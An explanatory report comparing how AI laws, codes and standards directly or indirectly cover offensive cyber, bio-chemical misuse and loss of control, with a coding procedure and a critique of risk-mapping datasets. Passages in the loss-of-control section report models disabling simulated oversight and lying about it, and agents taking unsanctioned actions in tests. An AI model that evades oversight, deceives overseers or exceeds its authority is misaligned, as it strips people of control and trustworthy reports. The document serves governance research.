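# How AI governance frameworks identify extreme risks: comparing direct and indirect coverage

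## Extreme AI risks and the texts that govern them

An AI governance framework is an official text, or set of texts, on how people and organisations should handle the risks of artificial intelligence. Parliaments pass some of these texts as laws. Regulators, standards bodies and groups of governments publish others as codes of practice, technical standards, guidance or declarations. Only some frameworks cover extreme risks, meaning those that could cause mass casualties, very large damage or an irreversible loss of human control over AI, and some do so much more explicitly than others.

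Suppose one rule requires a developer to assess whether its model could help someone make a chemical weapon, while another requires only that the developer "ensure safety". A chatbot that taught a novice to make a nerve agent would arguably breach both. But under the first rule, the developer must assess that risk before anything goes wrong, and a regulator knows what to ask for. The second rule leaves open whether "safety" covers deliberate misuse, and the developer, the regulator and a court might each decide differently.

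A governance text covers a risk directly if it names the risk, and indirectly if it only sets a general duty broad enough to include it. Both kinds of coverage occur in existing texts. According to METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must assess and mitigate risks including those from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, compares that code with a United States text that prescribes no specific types of risk and only describes the characteristics of trustworthy AI systems.

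### Three categories of risk

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest reference for definitions of the risks. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of the expert panel that gave technical feedback on the report, though the panel endorsed no particular policy. Three of the eight risks in the report recur in laws on the most advanced AI and in the safety policies that AI companies publish.

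Offensive cyber is the use of AI to carry out or materially assist cyberattacks, for example by finding a flaw in a hospital's software and writing code to exploit it. In November 2025, one AI developer disclosed that an attacker had used its models to automate 80 to 90 per cent of an intrusion, stepping in only at critical decision points. The category excludes attacks on the AI system itself, such as prompt injection, in which an attacker manipulates a model through malicious inputs. This distinction matters when comparing texts, because a document on "AI security" may discuss prompt injection at length but not cover the use of AI to carry out attacks.

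Bio-chemical misuse is the use of AI to develop, obtain or use biological or chemical weapons. For example, a novice might ask a chatbot why a toxin synthesis keeps failing and get a useful answer. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 per cent of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. In an early demonstration with a more specialised tool, researchers made trivial modifications to software designed to make molecules less toxic so that it made them more toxic. Experts disagree about how much this raises the real danger. An attacker still needs equipment, regulated materials and the ability to carry out complex procedures, and the studies that might settle the question could breach weapons treaties or national security law. Legislators often place bio-chemical misuse within the wider CBRN category, which also covers radiological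 and nuclear weapons.

Loss of control covers scenarios in which one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. An example is a system that copies itself to outside servers and keeps running after its developer tries to switch it off. According to Bengio and colleagues, loss of control would require a system with the capability to undermine human control, a propensity to use that capability harmfully, and a deployment that gives it the opportunity. In laboratory tests, models that researchers told to pursue a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and, when confronted, made false statements about having done so. Based on evidence published before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities to cause loss of control. Some experts they cite consider it implausible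 at any date, while others think it could lead to human extinction.

In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) note that in July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute and two leading developers each published accounts of AI agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems and people during capability tests. The Institute recorded nineteen such events across ten evaluation runs. These events fall well short of irreversible loss of control, but they show that cyber and control risks can overlap, since an agent that attacks an outside system without instruction poses both.

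Bengio and colleagues class cyberattacks and weapons development as malicious use, and loss of control as a malfunction. The difference probably matters for law, because existing bans on hacking or making chemical weapons apply to anyone who intends harm, whatever tools they use. When a system escapes its developer's control, there may be no such person, so a legislature that leaves this risk out of its AI rules can rely less on older law to cover it.

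### "Systemic", "catastrophic" and "extreme"

Legislators seldom write the phrase "extreme risk" into law. They write "systemic" or "catastrophic", and neither word has a stable meaning.

The *International AI Safety Report* and the EU's AI Act define "systemic risk" differently. The report, by Bengio and colleagues, uses the term for risks that arise from the widespread deployment of AI across society and the economy, such as disruption of the labour market. The Act uses it for risks specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, and the accompanying code includes CBRN weapons, offensive cyber, loss of control and harmful manipulation under the term. Help with a chemical weapon is therefore a systemic risk in EU law but a risk from malicious use in the report. Someone who searched both texts for "systemic risk" and compared the results would be comparing different kinds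 of risk, such as weapons and unemployment.

Definitions of "catastrophic" differ mainly in scale. METR summarises the threshold in California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, as death or injury of more than 50 people, or more than one billion dollars of damage, by one of several listed routes. Chin uses a definition from the research literature in which a catastrophe means something like several million fatalities or severe disruption of the global order. Counting only people harmed, the Californian threshold is tens of thousands of times lower. Chin reserves "existential" for catastrophic risks that threaten to destroy humanity's long-term potential. "Extreme" serves as an umbrella term for all of these because it has no statutory threshold of its own.

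### Kinds of text and what "binding" means

An instrument is a single act, code or standard, and a provision is a single article, section or clause within it. Instruments differ in who issues them and in the consequences of ignoring them.

| Kind of instrument | Who issues it | Legal force | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute or regulation | A legislature | Binds those it names, usually on pain of fines | EU AI Act; California's SB 53 |
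| Code of practice | Experts, industry or a regulator, often under a statute | Voluntary to sign, but can serve as a route to compliance | EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice |
| Technical standard | A standards body such as ISO or IEC | Voluntary unless a law or contract requires it | ISO/IEC 42001 |
| Guidance | A ministry, agency or regional body | No penalty of its own | China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 |
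| Declaration | Governments, often at a summit | Political commitment only | Bletchley Declaration of 2023 |
| Treaty | States | Binds the states that join, which then act through their own law | Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI |

A provision is binding if breaching it has legal consequences. A full description of its legal force also includes whom it binds and what those consequences are. Under SB 53, for example, a large developer that breaks the rules faces a civil penalty of up to one million dollars per violation. Legal force also depends on where the text appears in the instrument, because only the operative text creates duties or powers. A preamble or recital may mention chemical weapons without requiring anyone to do anything about them.

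The line between binding and voluntary texts is less clear than the table suggests, because a statute can give force to a text that is not binding by itself. A speaker in the talk *The EU Code of Practice* describes the EU code as a kind of standard, though technically not one, written to help companies comply with a binding regulation. A company may decline to sign it, as Meta has, but must then show by other adequate means that it complies with the Act. In California, large developers must publish their own safety frameworks, and the state can fine those that do not follow them. This gives legal force to corporate policies, which are not themselves governance frameworks.

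*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out that the main AI standards, ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 23894, primarily address narrow systems that do one kind of task, and that standards bodies largely developed them before general-purpose AI arrived. Standards also define "risk" differently. ISO/IEC Guide 51, on safety, defines it as the probability and severity of harm. ISO 31000, the general standard for risk management, defines it as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, which includes opportunities. A company could therefore follow ISO 31000 carefully and still treat weapons misuse mainly as a threat to its reputation.

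Schwab and colleagues examined twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, that host no developer of the most advanced models, and found that only 22 per cent of the relevant provisions are in binding law. Three-quarters of the binding instruments do not define general-purpose AI. The definitions are concentrated in guidance and strategy documents, where precise wording has the least consequence. A comparison that counted every mention equally would miss these differences. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026), which matches an ISO standard with a US framework and the EU AI Act, finds that differences in legal status help determine whether such a match is sound or fails unnoticed.

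### General-purpose models, frontier models and training compute

Most rules on extreme risk apply to a class of AI that EU law calls the "general-purpose AI model", which displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many downstream products. A model, such as GPT-5, is the trained component; a system, such as ChatGPT, adds the interface, filters and tools around it. Schwab and colleagues argue that developers establish dangerous capabilities when they train a model, and that every system built on it inherits them. An inspector who looks at only one customer-service application will not see what the underlying model can do.

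A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of capability. Bengio and colleagues describe frontier AI as "particularly capable" general-purpose AI. That description suits a scientific report, but a company can't use it to tell whether a statute applies to it. Legislators have therefore looked for a measurable criterion, and most have chosen training compute.

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) performed over a whole training run. Each operation is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. A chip's speed, by contrast, is measured in operations per second. The EU sets its main threshold for models with systemic risk at 10²⁵ FLOP, and California sets its threshold for frontier models at 10²⁶. A chip that performed 10¹⁵ operations a second would take about 317 years to reach the EU threshold. Ten thousand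 such chips running without pause would reach it in under twelve days and would reach California's in about 116 days.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the case for compute thresholds. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and greater capability can bring greater risk. Compute is also a physical resource with a concentrated supply chain, so authorities can detect and measure it more easily than, say, the quality of training data. Defenders of these thresholds describe them only as an "initial filter" for picking out models that deserve a closer look.

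Objections to legal compute thresholds concern how well they identify capable models. Models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable, but this pattern is not guaranteed to hold, and better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given capability. Researchers also disagree on whether to count the compute that developers use to refine a model after its initial training, or that users consume when running it. This dispute has become more important because, according to Bengio and colleagues, improvements increasingly come from these two sources. They also describe distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a more powerful one, so a training run far below the legal threshold can produce a capable model.

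Lawmakers have built in some correction to the compute thresholds. The European AI Office, which supervises the EU rules, can exempt a model above the threshold or include one below it, and California reserves most obligations for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. There is little agreement on where to set the threshold. In the proposals for international treaties that Scholefield and colleagues collected, the first threshold ranges from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. The lowest is a hundred-thousandth of California's threshold.

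Compute thresholds determine which developers must address a named risk. Under EU rules, a developer whose largest model took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train must address CBRN weapons and loss of control, unless the AI Office exempts the model. The same developer has no such duty under California's SB 53, although that law also names both risks.

### Who compares these texts, and why

Developers compare these texts in order to comply with them. A company that sells the same model in Europe and the United States needs to know which duties overlap and which are strictest, and METR's summary compares them. California generally allows 15 days to report a critical safety incident, while New York and Illinois will allow 72 hours once their laws take effect in January 2027. The EU code allows between 2 and 15 days, depending on the harm. For compliance, binding provisions and their deadlines matter most,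 and summit declarations hardly matter.

Legislators look for models to copy and gaps to fill. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, compares US state bills with international approaches as a possible blueprint for a federal law. It identifies four recurring measures for frontier developers, including a regularly updated safety framework. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) finds that finance and healthcare receive comparatively little AI-specific coverage across 684 federal documents, although experts rate both sectors as relatively vulnerable. The study acknowledges an important limitation. All its documents address AI directly, and older financial or medical law may already provide some protection. Legislators can therefore treat sparse coverage as a reason to investigate, but not as proof that protection is missing.

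Diplomats and their advisers want common ground. Scholefield and colleagues reviewed treaty proposals to find where they agree, and Schwab and colleagues offer their dataset to show where national regimes could align and where coordination would have to start from scratch. For this purpose, a non-binding text can be nearly as useful as a statute. If two governments have already described loss of control in similar words, even in unenforceable guidance, their negotiators can start from a draft definition.

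## How a provision is classed as direct, indirect or absent coverage

Researchers do not appear to have agreed on how to decide whether a text covers a risk, and "direct" and "indirect" coverage have no standard definition in comparisons of AI governance. The nearest published equivalent is the codebook of Schwab and colleagues, who attach a label such as "CBRN" or "loss of control" to a provision only if a specific passage supports it. They never infer the label from the industry that the text regulates. Another label, "cross-cutting", marks duties that are not tied to any one kind of risk. The specific labels correspond roughly to direct coverage and the cross-cutting label to indirect coverage, though the codebook does not specify which unnamed risks a cross-cutting duty covers.

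As a working definition, coverage is direct if a provision names the risk or describes it unmistakably. Coverage is indirect if the provision does neither but contains a duty or concept broad enough that an actor who ignored the risk would fail to comply. Otherwise, coverage is absent.

### The procedure, applied to an invented act

Suppose an AI act contains these two passages, both invented:

> Recital 4: Advanced AI models may help criminals develop chemical weapons. Article 7: Before releasing an advanced AI model, its provider shall assess and reduce serious risks to public safety. A provider that fails to do so is liable to a fine.

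The coder, the person who classifies passages, first chooses a unit to classify. If the unit is the whole act, the coder records that the act is binding and that it names chemical weapons. Both statements are true, but together they wrongly suggest that the act contains a binding duty that names chemical weapons. Classifying each provision separately avoids this mistake. Schwab and colleagues create one record for each section of an instrument by default. They caution that the number of records shows where an instrument's governance content is concentrated but is a poor measure of how strong its obligations are.

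Some provisions only make sense together with others. A definition or annex imposes no duty by itself, but it supplies the content of any duty that refers to it. If Article 7 required providers to assess "systemic risks", and Article 2 defined these to include chemical weapons, the coder would read the two together and class Article 7 as direct coverage.

The coder then copies the passage word for word and checks, for each risk separately, whether the passage names it. Recital 4 names chemical weapons but not biological ones. Article 7 names no extreme risk, so the coder asks whether its duty is broad enough to cover any. Releasing a nerve agent or disabling a hospital with a cyberattack is a serious risk to public safety on any reading. A model that copies itself to outside servers and resists shutdown probably is too, but a provider might argue that it has not yet endangered anyone. The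 coder notes that doubt beside the entry.

Finally, the coder records where the passage appears and what legal force it has. Recital 4 creates no duty, but a court might use it to interpret Article 7, and it would support reading "public safety" to include protection from deliberate misuse.

| Passage | Risk | Coverage | Place in the text | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recital 4 | Bio-chemical misuse | Direct (chemical only) | Preamble | Creates no duty |
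| Article 7 | Bio-chemical misuse | Indirect | Operative text | Binds providers, with a fine |
| Article 7 | Offensive cyber | Indirect | Operative text | Binds providers, with a fine |
| Article 7 | Loss of control | Indirect, open to dispute | Operative text | Binds providers, with a fine |

### When a general duty is too general

Almost any general safety duty could be read as covering every risk indirectly. For example, "Providers shall ensure that AI is safe" could apply to nerve agents, power cuts and faulty medical advice. If every such clause counted, nearly every country with an AI law would have indirect coverage of all three extreme risks, and the category would be of little use for comparing them.

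The condition about ignoring the risk is meant to prevent this. The coder imagines a provider that does everything else the provision asks but gives no thought to the risk. If that provider would be in breach, and the coder can point to the words it has breached, coverage is indirect. If the provider could still comply in full, coverage is absent. For example, a provider that never checked whether its model would help make a nerve agent has left a serious risk to public safety unassessed, so it breaches the invented Article 7. The same provider would comply with a clause that only requires a published summary of training data, however dangerous its model is.

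For guidance and other non-binding texts, "breach" here means failing to do what the text recommends, whether or not any penalty follows. The text must still give an identifiable actor something to do. "AI should benefit humanity" does not, so nobody can breach it. Schwab and colleagues apply a similar filter, the "prescriptive gate", which requires an instrument to contain at least one passage that directs an identified actor to do something. They exempt national strategies and record the aspirations in them with a qualification.

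The word "safe" remains difficult even with this limit. Schwab and colleagues cite the vocabulary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, in which a system is safe if, under defined conditions, it does not endanger life, health, property or the environment. If the "defined conditions" are those of intended use, a provider could argue that a criminal's use of the model falls outside them. A duty drafted in these terms would cover dangerous malfunctions, including some forms of loss of control, but arguably not the model's help with a weapon. The breach test can't settle that argument, but it shows the coder which words the argument depends on, and the entry should then be "indirect, open to dispute".

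### Three common confusions

Many errors are likely to come from clauses whose vocabulary resembles that of an extreme risk. All the clauses below are invented.

The first pair concerns cyberattacks:

> The provider shall protect the model against cyberattack, including data poisoning and manipulated inputs. The provider shall test whether the model can find and exploit flaws in other people's software.

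The testing clause covers offensive cyber directly, although it does not contain the word "cyberattack". A search for that word would find only the clause on protecting the model, where coverage of offensive cyber is classed as absent because the model is the target of the attack.

A provision can reduce a risk without covering it. A clause that requires a provider to secure its model reduces the risk of offensive cyber, because a thief who steals a capable model can use it to attack others. But a provider could comply fully with the clause and still sell hacking assistance to anyone who paid, so the clause does not cover offensive cyber.

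The same confusion arises over testing. Schwab and colleagues point out that penetration testing and vulnerability scanning measure whether outsiders can get into a system, not whether the system endangers people. Red-teaming, in which testers act as adversaries, can serve either purpose. A clause that requires "red-teaming" without further detail therefore leaves it unclear whether testers must look for offensive capabilities.

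Clauses that encourage defensive uses of AI also need careful classification. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a summary of the report by Bengio and colleagues, notes that restrictions on harmful cyber uses can slow defensive work, such as developing agents that find vulnerabilities before attackers do. A national strategy that funds such agents promotes a capability that attackers also want, so it covers offensive cyber only if it also addresses the agents' misuse.

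Human oversight is easy to mistake for protection against loss of control:

> A person shall review every decision by an AI system to refuse a loan before the decision takes effect.
>
> The operator shall test whether the system resists being shut down.

The loan clause is classed as absent coverage of loss of control. It protects applicants from unfair or mistaken decisions, but it relies on the system waiting for the reviewer, which can't be relied on in a loss of control. A bank could review every refusal without ever asking whether the system might evade its reviewers. The shutdown clause is classed as direct coverage because it describes a central feature of loss of control.

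Other oversight clauses fall between these two. "The provider shall ensure that people can effectively oversee and stop the system" doesn't describe a system that resists, but a provider that released one would be in breach, so coverage is indirect. A real example is India's AI Governance Guidelines of 2025, which call for human approval of a system's critical autonomous actions. Schwab and colleagues treat this as one formulation of loss of control. A stricter coder might call it indirect, because the approval step does not by itself address a system that finds a way around it. The assessment framework of New South Wales in Australia is much less open to dispute, because it includes limits on self-replication and real-time "kill switches".

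Rules on illegal content can also look broader than they are:

> The provider shall prevent the model from generating content that is illegal under national law.
>
> The provider shall prevent the model from giving material help to anyone seeking to make a toxic agent capable of mass casualties.

Much of the help that Inside Privacy lists, such as laboratory instructions and answers to technical questions, could be lawful in itself. A student and a poisoner may need the same explanation of why a reaction keeps failing. A provider could therefore block all illegal content and still help the poisoner.

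The illegal-content clause does not by itself cover bio-chemical misuse. It counts as indirect coverage if the coder can cite a national law that makes the relevant instructions illegal, and then only for the material that law prohibits. The toxic-agents clause directly covers the chemical part of the risk, even though it does not use the word "weapon". It applies to the help the model gives, whether or not the answer's text is lawful.

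### Routes of indirect coverage

Indirect coverage can come from an open-ended duty to manage risk, a compute threshold, the definition of an incident, or older law that does not mention AI. These sources differ in whom they bind and when they take effect, so an entry needs more detail than the word "indirect".

An open-ended duty, such as the invented Article 7, requires an actor to identify and reduce risks without giving a closed list. It can cover risks that nobody had thought of when the legislature passed the act, which a closed list cannot do. However, the provider is the first to judge which risks are serious, and it may leave one out. Outsiders may not find out, since fewer than a quarter of the risk-assessment provisions that Schwab and colleagues collected require anyone to share the result with a named authority.

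A compute threshold covers no risk by itself, so the coder has to look at the duty attached to it. If providers only have to register models trained with more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations, they can comply without addressing chemical weapons, so coverage of that risk is absent. If they must manage serious risks, coverage is indirect. The threshold strengthens that reading because it suggests the legislature was concerned about what highly capable models can do.

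South Korea's Framework Act places risk-management duties on AI businesses but, according to Schwab and colleagues, names no catastrophic risk. A decree made under the act sets three conditions that a model must meet together. One is a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and the others concern how advanced the model is and how severe its effects could be. A Korean provider whose model crosses the threshold may therefore still be outside the rules if the model fails another condition. In EU law, crossing a compute threshold creates a presumption that the model has systemic risk, which the provider may try to rebut. The coder should therefore record how a threshold works as well as its number.

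An incident definition covers a risk if the harms it lists include the harm the risk would cause. Schwab and colleagues use an OECD definition that includes death, serious harm to health, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Deaths from a nerve agent would qualify, as would a cyberattack that permanently damaged a power grid. A duty to report such incidents therefore covers both, even though the definition doesn't mention nerve agents or cyberattacks.

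This route is weak because the duty to report begins only after the harm. If a model escapes from a test environment and its developer recovers it before it does damage, the developer doesn't have to report it under a definition based on harm. This matters most for loss of control, where a near miss might be the last useful warning. Reporting systems that governments borrow from other fields may also fail to cover an AI incident, however serious, if it involves no data breach, service outage or suspicious transaction.

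A small change can make an existing system count as direct coverage. India's computer emergency response team already required organisations to report certain cyber incidents within six hours. Its guidelines now include AI-assisted exploitation among the events to report, so they directly cover offensive cyber uses of AI.

Older laws on weapons, computer crime and export control can apply to AI without mentioning it. Under the breach test, a hacker who uses an AI agent breaches computer-crime law, but the developer that failed to test its model for hacking ability may not, unless the law also covers those who supply tools or assistance. Coverage could therefore be indirect for users and absent for developers.

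Export controls could apply to a developer that sends a model or technical help abroad, if the particular statute's list of controlled technology or catch-all clause is worded broadly enough to cover the transfer.

Any comparison needs a separate category for older laws. Many states restrict chemical weapons and hacking regardless of what they have done about AI, so including these laws in the general count would suggest that some legislatures had considered AI risk when they never had. If the laws were left out entirely, a country with strict weapons laws would look unprotected.

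### The scope test of Schwab and colleagues

Classifying provisions starts with choosing which texts to read. Schwab and colleagues published the eight-step flow chart they used to make this choice. An instrument can qualify by defining general-purpose AI or a recognised subclass such as generative AI. It can also qualify without a definition if its operative provisions respond to risks specific to general-purpose AI in at least one of four areas: systemic risk assessment, model evaluation, prohibitions and their monitoring, and incident reporting.

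The researchers treat two risks, which they call "brightlines", as automatically meeting the requirement for a specific risk. One is loss of control, which includes systems that people cannot reliably correct or shut down, that circumvent oversight, or that recursively improve themselves. The other is CBRN uplift, meaning that advanced AI significantly increases someone's ability to develop or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A provision on either risk brings an instrument into scope even if the rest of the text concerns AI in general. They look for brightlines before asking whether a text is specific to general-purpose AI, because the reverse order tends to exclude a general AI law before anyone reaches its clause on weapons.

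For other risks, the test separates provisions that address a risk from provisions that were only prompted by it. Suppose a government circular mentions the rapid spread of chatbots and then requires agencies to keep an inventory of all their AI systems. The spread of chatbots prompted the circular, but the inventory requirement does not address any risk specific to chatbots, so the circular fails the test. The distinction resembles the one between a recital and an article, except that it also applies within operative text.

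A technology-neutral text must identify a harm specific to general-purpose AI, such as voice cloning, as something it regulates, and its operative text must explicitly cover AI-generated or AI-altered material or conduct. An election law aimed at synthetic recordings of candidates would meet both conditions if it stated that its ban includes AI-generated recordings. An ordinary fraud law would not, even though a court could use it to convict someone of fraud with a cloned voice.

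The test is designed to exclude most coverage through older laws. This suits a study of what states have deliberately done about general-purpose AI, but it means a blank in the results can't show that a country's law as a whole leaves chemical weapons or hacking unregulated.

Schwab and colleagues chose two brightlines, and offensive cyber is not one of them. They justify the choice by arguing that only advanced general-purpose AI poses these two risks, which is open to question. In their introduction, they also list offensive cyber capability among the risks that narrow systems do not carry, and the EU code, as Chin notes, places cyber offence beside CBRN risks and loss of control. Nor does chemical misuse always require a general-purpose model, since the molecule-design software that researchers modified to produce more toxic compounds was a specialised tool.

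The choice could affect the results. Suppose one general AI law has a clause against AI help with nerve agents, and another has a clause against AI help with attacks on hospitals. The nerve-agent clause automatically brings its law into scope. The hospital clause does not, so it would enter the dataset only if its law passed the general test. Schwab and colleagues found one prohibition on CBRN capabilities and none on offensive cyber capabilities. The test might explain part of that difference, but determining how much would require checking the excluded texts.

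Their label for cyber risks may distort the count in the opposite direction. It has no separate code for offensive use, so it can cover provisions on securing AI systems as well as those on attacks carried out with AI. The label applies to 21 risk-assessment provisions, compared with 11 each for CBRN and loss of control. Some of the 21 may be about security, so the counts do not show that governments address offensive cyber almost twice as often. A study of extreme risks would do better to treat offensive cyber as a third brightline and label attacks on AI separately.

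### Confirmed absence

An empty cell in a comparison can mean that a text contains nothing on a risk or that nobody checked. Telling which is true takes more evidence when the claim covers more texts. Someone who has read an entire act, including its annexes, can report that it contains nothing on loss of control. To report the same about a country, they would have to search everything it has issued that might address that risk.

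Schwab and colleagues set a stopping rule for that search. The team could record a confirmed absence only after a researcher had examined every class of official source for the jurisdiction, including gazettes, statute databases and regulators' guidance, and an outside expert had reviewed the resulting report without identifying another instrument. If the researcher could not finish the search, the entry was "coverage uncertain". The cut-off date was 30 July 2026, so later laws would not contradict the entries.

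The dataset contains 205 confirmed absences, but each concerns a kind of duty, such as incident reporting, rather than a kind of risk. The listed search terms also describe types of AI and types of duty. So none of the 205 entries shows that a country has no provision on chemical weapons or offensive cyber operations. To show that, researchers would need to search both AI law and older law, in the language of the source, for words such as "pathogen", "toxic agent" or "unauthorised access".

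A confirmed absence is also less certain than a positive finding, which anyone can check by reading the passage. Schwab and colleagues accept that a search with more resources or by native speakers could overturn some of the absences they confirmed. For texts in Arabic, German, Hebrew and Korean, they relied on AI-assisted translation with further checks.

Defence and national security were left out because governments often do not publish their rules in these fields, and an unpublished rule looks the same as no rule. Governments are especially likely to keep rules on weapons and offensive cyber secret, so a search of public documents may often support only a classification of "coverage uncertain" for a country's coverage of either subject.

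## How large collections of documents are mapped to risks

Classifying the provisions of one act by hand is slow but feasible. To classify a thousand documents, researchers need a pipeline, which usually has five stages. They assemble a corpus (the documents to study) and choose a taxonomy (a fixed list of risks). Coders, who may be people or language models, then judge whether each document covers each risk. The researchers validate the coding, often by comparing several coders' judgements of the same documents. Finally, they aggregate thousands of judgements into totals or scores.

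An error can enter at any stage, and the final number does not show where. If a map shows few documents on loss of control, legislators may have ignored the risk, but the corpus may also omit the texts that cover it, the taxonomy may list it under another name, or the coder may have missed it.

### The AGORA archive

The MIT AI Risk Initiative, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, have applied this method to more than 1,000 documents. Their corpus is CSET's AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA). *Introducing AGORA* (2024) describes it as an archive of AI laws and policies that held several hundred documents at its launch in July 2024 and has kept growing. People and software share the work of collecting, screening and annotating the texts.

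AGORA accepts only documents that directly and substantively address the development, deployment or use of AI. The Emerging Technology Observatory, the part of CSET that runs the archive, gives securities regulation, civil rights law and the common law of torts as examples of what this excludes. The same rule would exclude a general ban on chemical weapons or a computer-crime act. The Observatory also acknowledges that AGORA is missing some documents within its scope.

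*Risk Subdomain*, a results page from the MIT AI Risk Initiative, describes the corpus as predominantly English-language US government documents, most of them federal. It says the coverage patterns "should not be taken as representative of the global AI governance landscape". The totals therefore can't be used to compare, say, the EU and China. Sorting the results by jurisdiction helps only a little, because the number of documents listed for each country depends partly on how thoroughly the archive has collected that country's texts.

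The totals are also an unreliable guide to American law, because a bill that died in committee counts as much as a statute in force. The MIT AI Risk Initiative classes the overwhelming majority of the documents as "hard law", but only 43 per cent of those are enacted, while 46 per cent are defunct and the rest are proposals. Counting them equally is reasonable for studying what legislators have paid attention to, but it is of little use for determining what the law requires.

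The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA* covers 147 AI-related laws that Congress enacted between January 2020 and March 2025. Most come from National Defense Authorization Acts, the annual laws that set policy for the US military, and apply to national security. A collection skewed this way would probably mention weapons often, whether or not Congress had considered that a chatbot could help a novice make a toxin.

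Entries also differ greatly in size. Some are single sections of larger acts, such as one on a hydrology research fellowship programme at the National Weather Service, while others are whole executive orders.

### The risk categories and the scoring scale

The project classifies the documents using the MIT AI Risk Domain Taxonomy, which divides AI risks into seven domains and 24 subdomains. The taxonomy belongs to the same initiative as the MIT AI Risk Repository, which catalogues more than 1,700 risks, according to *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026). By contrast, IBM's AI Risk Atlas groups risks by the stages of a system's life, and the Chinese standards committee TC260 sorts them by source instead of area of harm.

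None of the 24 subdomains matches one extreme risk exactly. Three come close.

| MIT subdomain | What it includes | Extreme risks it touches |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm | Malware, autonomous weapons, CBRN weapons, high-yield explosives | Offensive cyber and bio-chemical misuse |
| AI possessing dangerous capabilities | Cyber-offence, weapons development, deception, persuasion, self-proliferation | All three |
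| AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values | Misaligned behaviour, including power-seeking and self-proliferation | Loss of control |

The weapons subdomain is the most problematic for a study of extreme risks. It would include a bill on AI-written malware, a military policy on autonomous drones and a rule against AI help with nerve agents, and the count wouldn't distinguish between them. The dangerous-capabilities subdomain overlaps with the other two, so a document requiring developers to test models for hacking ability could be counted twice. The sum of the three totals would therefore be the number of mentions, including duplicates, rather than the number of documents.

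Another subdomain, "loss of human agency and autonomy", covers people who hand important decisions to AI and gradually become less able to shape their own lives. This is a different risk from loss of control, despite the similar name, and a law could address it at length without covering AI systems that resist shutdown.

Each document receives a score from 1 to 3 for each subdomain. A score of 1 means the document doesn't mention the risk. A score of 2 means it mentions the risk briefly, in no more than a few sentences, with no specific measures. A score of 3, "good coverage", requires comprehensive measures with clear procedures, typically described in at least a paragraph. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (learnbydoingwithsteven, 2026), an online summary of the project's latest update, reports that the researchers previously used a five-point scale and found three points more reliable.

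Under the rubric, a document covers a risk only if it addresses the risk itself. For example, general governance structures don't count as coverage of "governance failure" unless the text explains how those structures might fail. A broad duty to "reduce serious risks to public safety" should therefore score 1 for weapons, even though a provider that ignored weapons would breach it. The MIT map is designed to record direct coverage and counts most indirect coverage as no coverage.

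The scale also measures detail, which is a poor measure of legal force. A hypothetical statute might read, in full, "No person shall use AI to develop a biological weapon, on pain of imprisonment." It contains a specific measure, so it doesn't fit the description of a 2, but it lacks the procedures expected of a 3. A long voluntary guideline on the same subject would easily fit the description of a 3.

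### Language models as coders

Mapping 1,000 documents to 24 risks takes 24,000 judgements, not counting those needed to code sectors and actors. In *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (October 2025), Mylius, Slattery and colleagues presented a pilot that used a language model for this work. According to CSET's summary of the pilot, which has the same title, the team first had five language models and six human reviewers code the same six documents. It then chose Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and used it to classify more than 950 documents.

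The six documents came from several US jurisdictions. The researchers compared the cost of each approach, how consistent the coders were with one another, and whether people and models generally agreed. CSET's summary gives no agreement figures, and six documents would provide little evidence about agreement on rare risks. In the federal part of the corpus, about one document in eighteen mentions AI pursuing its own goals. A random sample of six of those documents would have a 71 per cent chance of containing no mention of this risk. A model could then agree perfectly with the reviewers by answering "not mentioned" every time, without showing that it could recognise a clause on loss of control.

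CSET's notice of the April 2026 update describes a corpus of more than 1,000 documents and lists further classifications, including each document's legislative status and the stage of an AI system's life it addresses. The team also changed its instructions to the model to make it less overconfident, according to learnbydoingwithsteven. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance* page, which presents results from a 23 March 2026 snapshot, reports that the researchers have evaluated the method's reliability and are using spot checks to find misclassifications while a systematic validation study is under way.

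The model has a known tendency to count the language of governance as coverage of governance failure. The pilot ranked "governance failure" among the most covered risks, but the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map*, an older results page, advises readers to disregard that ranking because the model doesn't interpret the category well enough. A text that sets up an oversight board contains many words such as "accountability" and "monitoring", and the model apparently counts them as a discussion of how oversight breaks down. It might similarly count a clause on protecting an AI system as coverage of AI-assisted cyberattacks, though the project doesn't report having found this.

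False positives distort the counts most for rare risks. If a model wrongly detected a risk in 5 per cent of the documents that don't discuss it, it would report loss of control in about 34 of 684 documents even if none of them covered it. For a risk that half the documents do discuss, the same error rate would add about 17 false reports to roughly 340 real ones. The project hasn't published this error rate for the extreme-risk subdomains, so nobody can yet correct the counts for it.

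### Measuring agreement between coders

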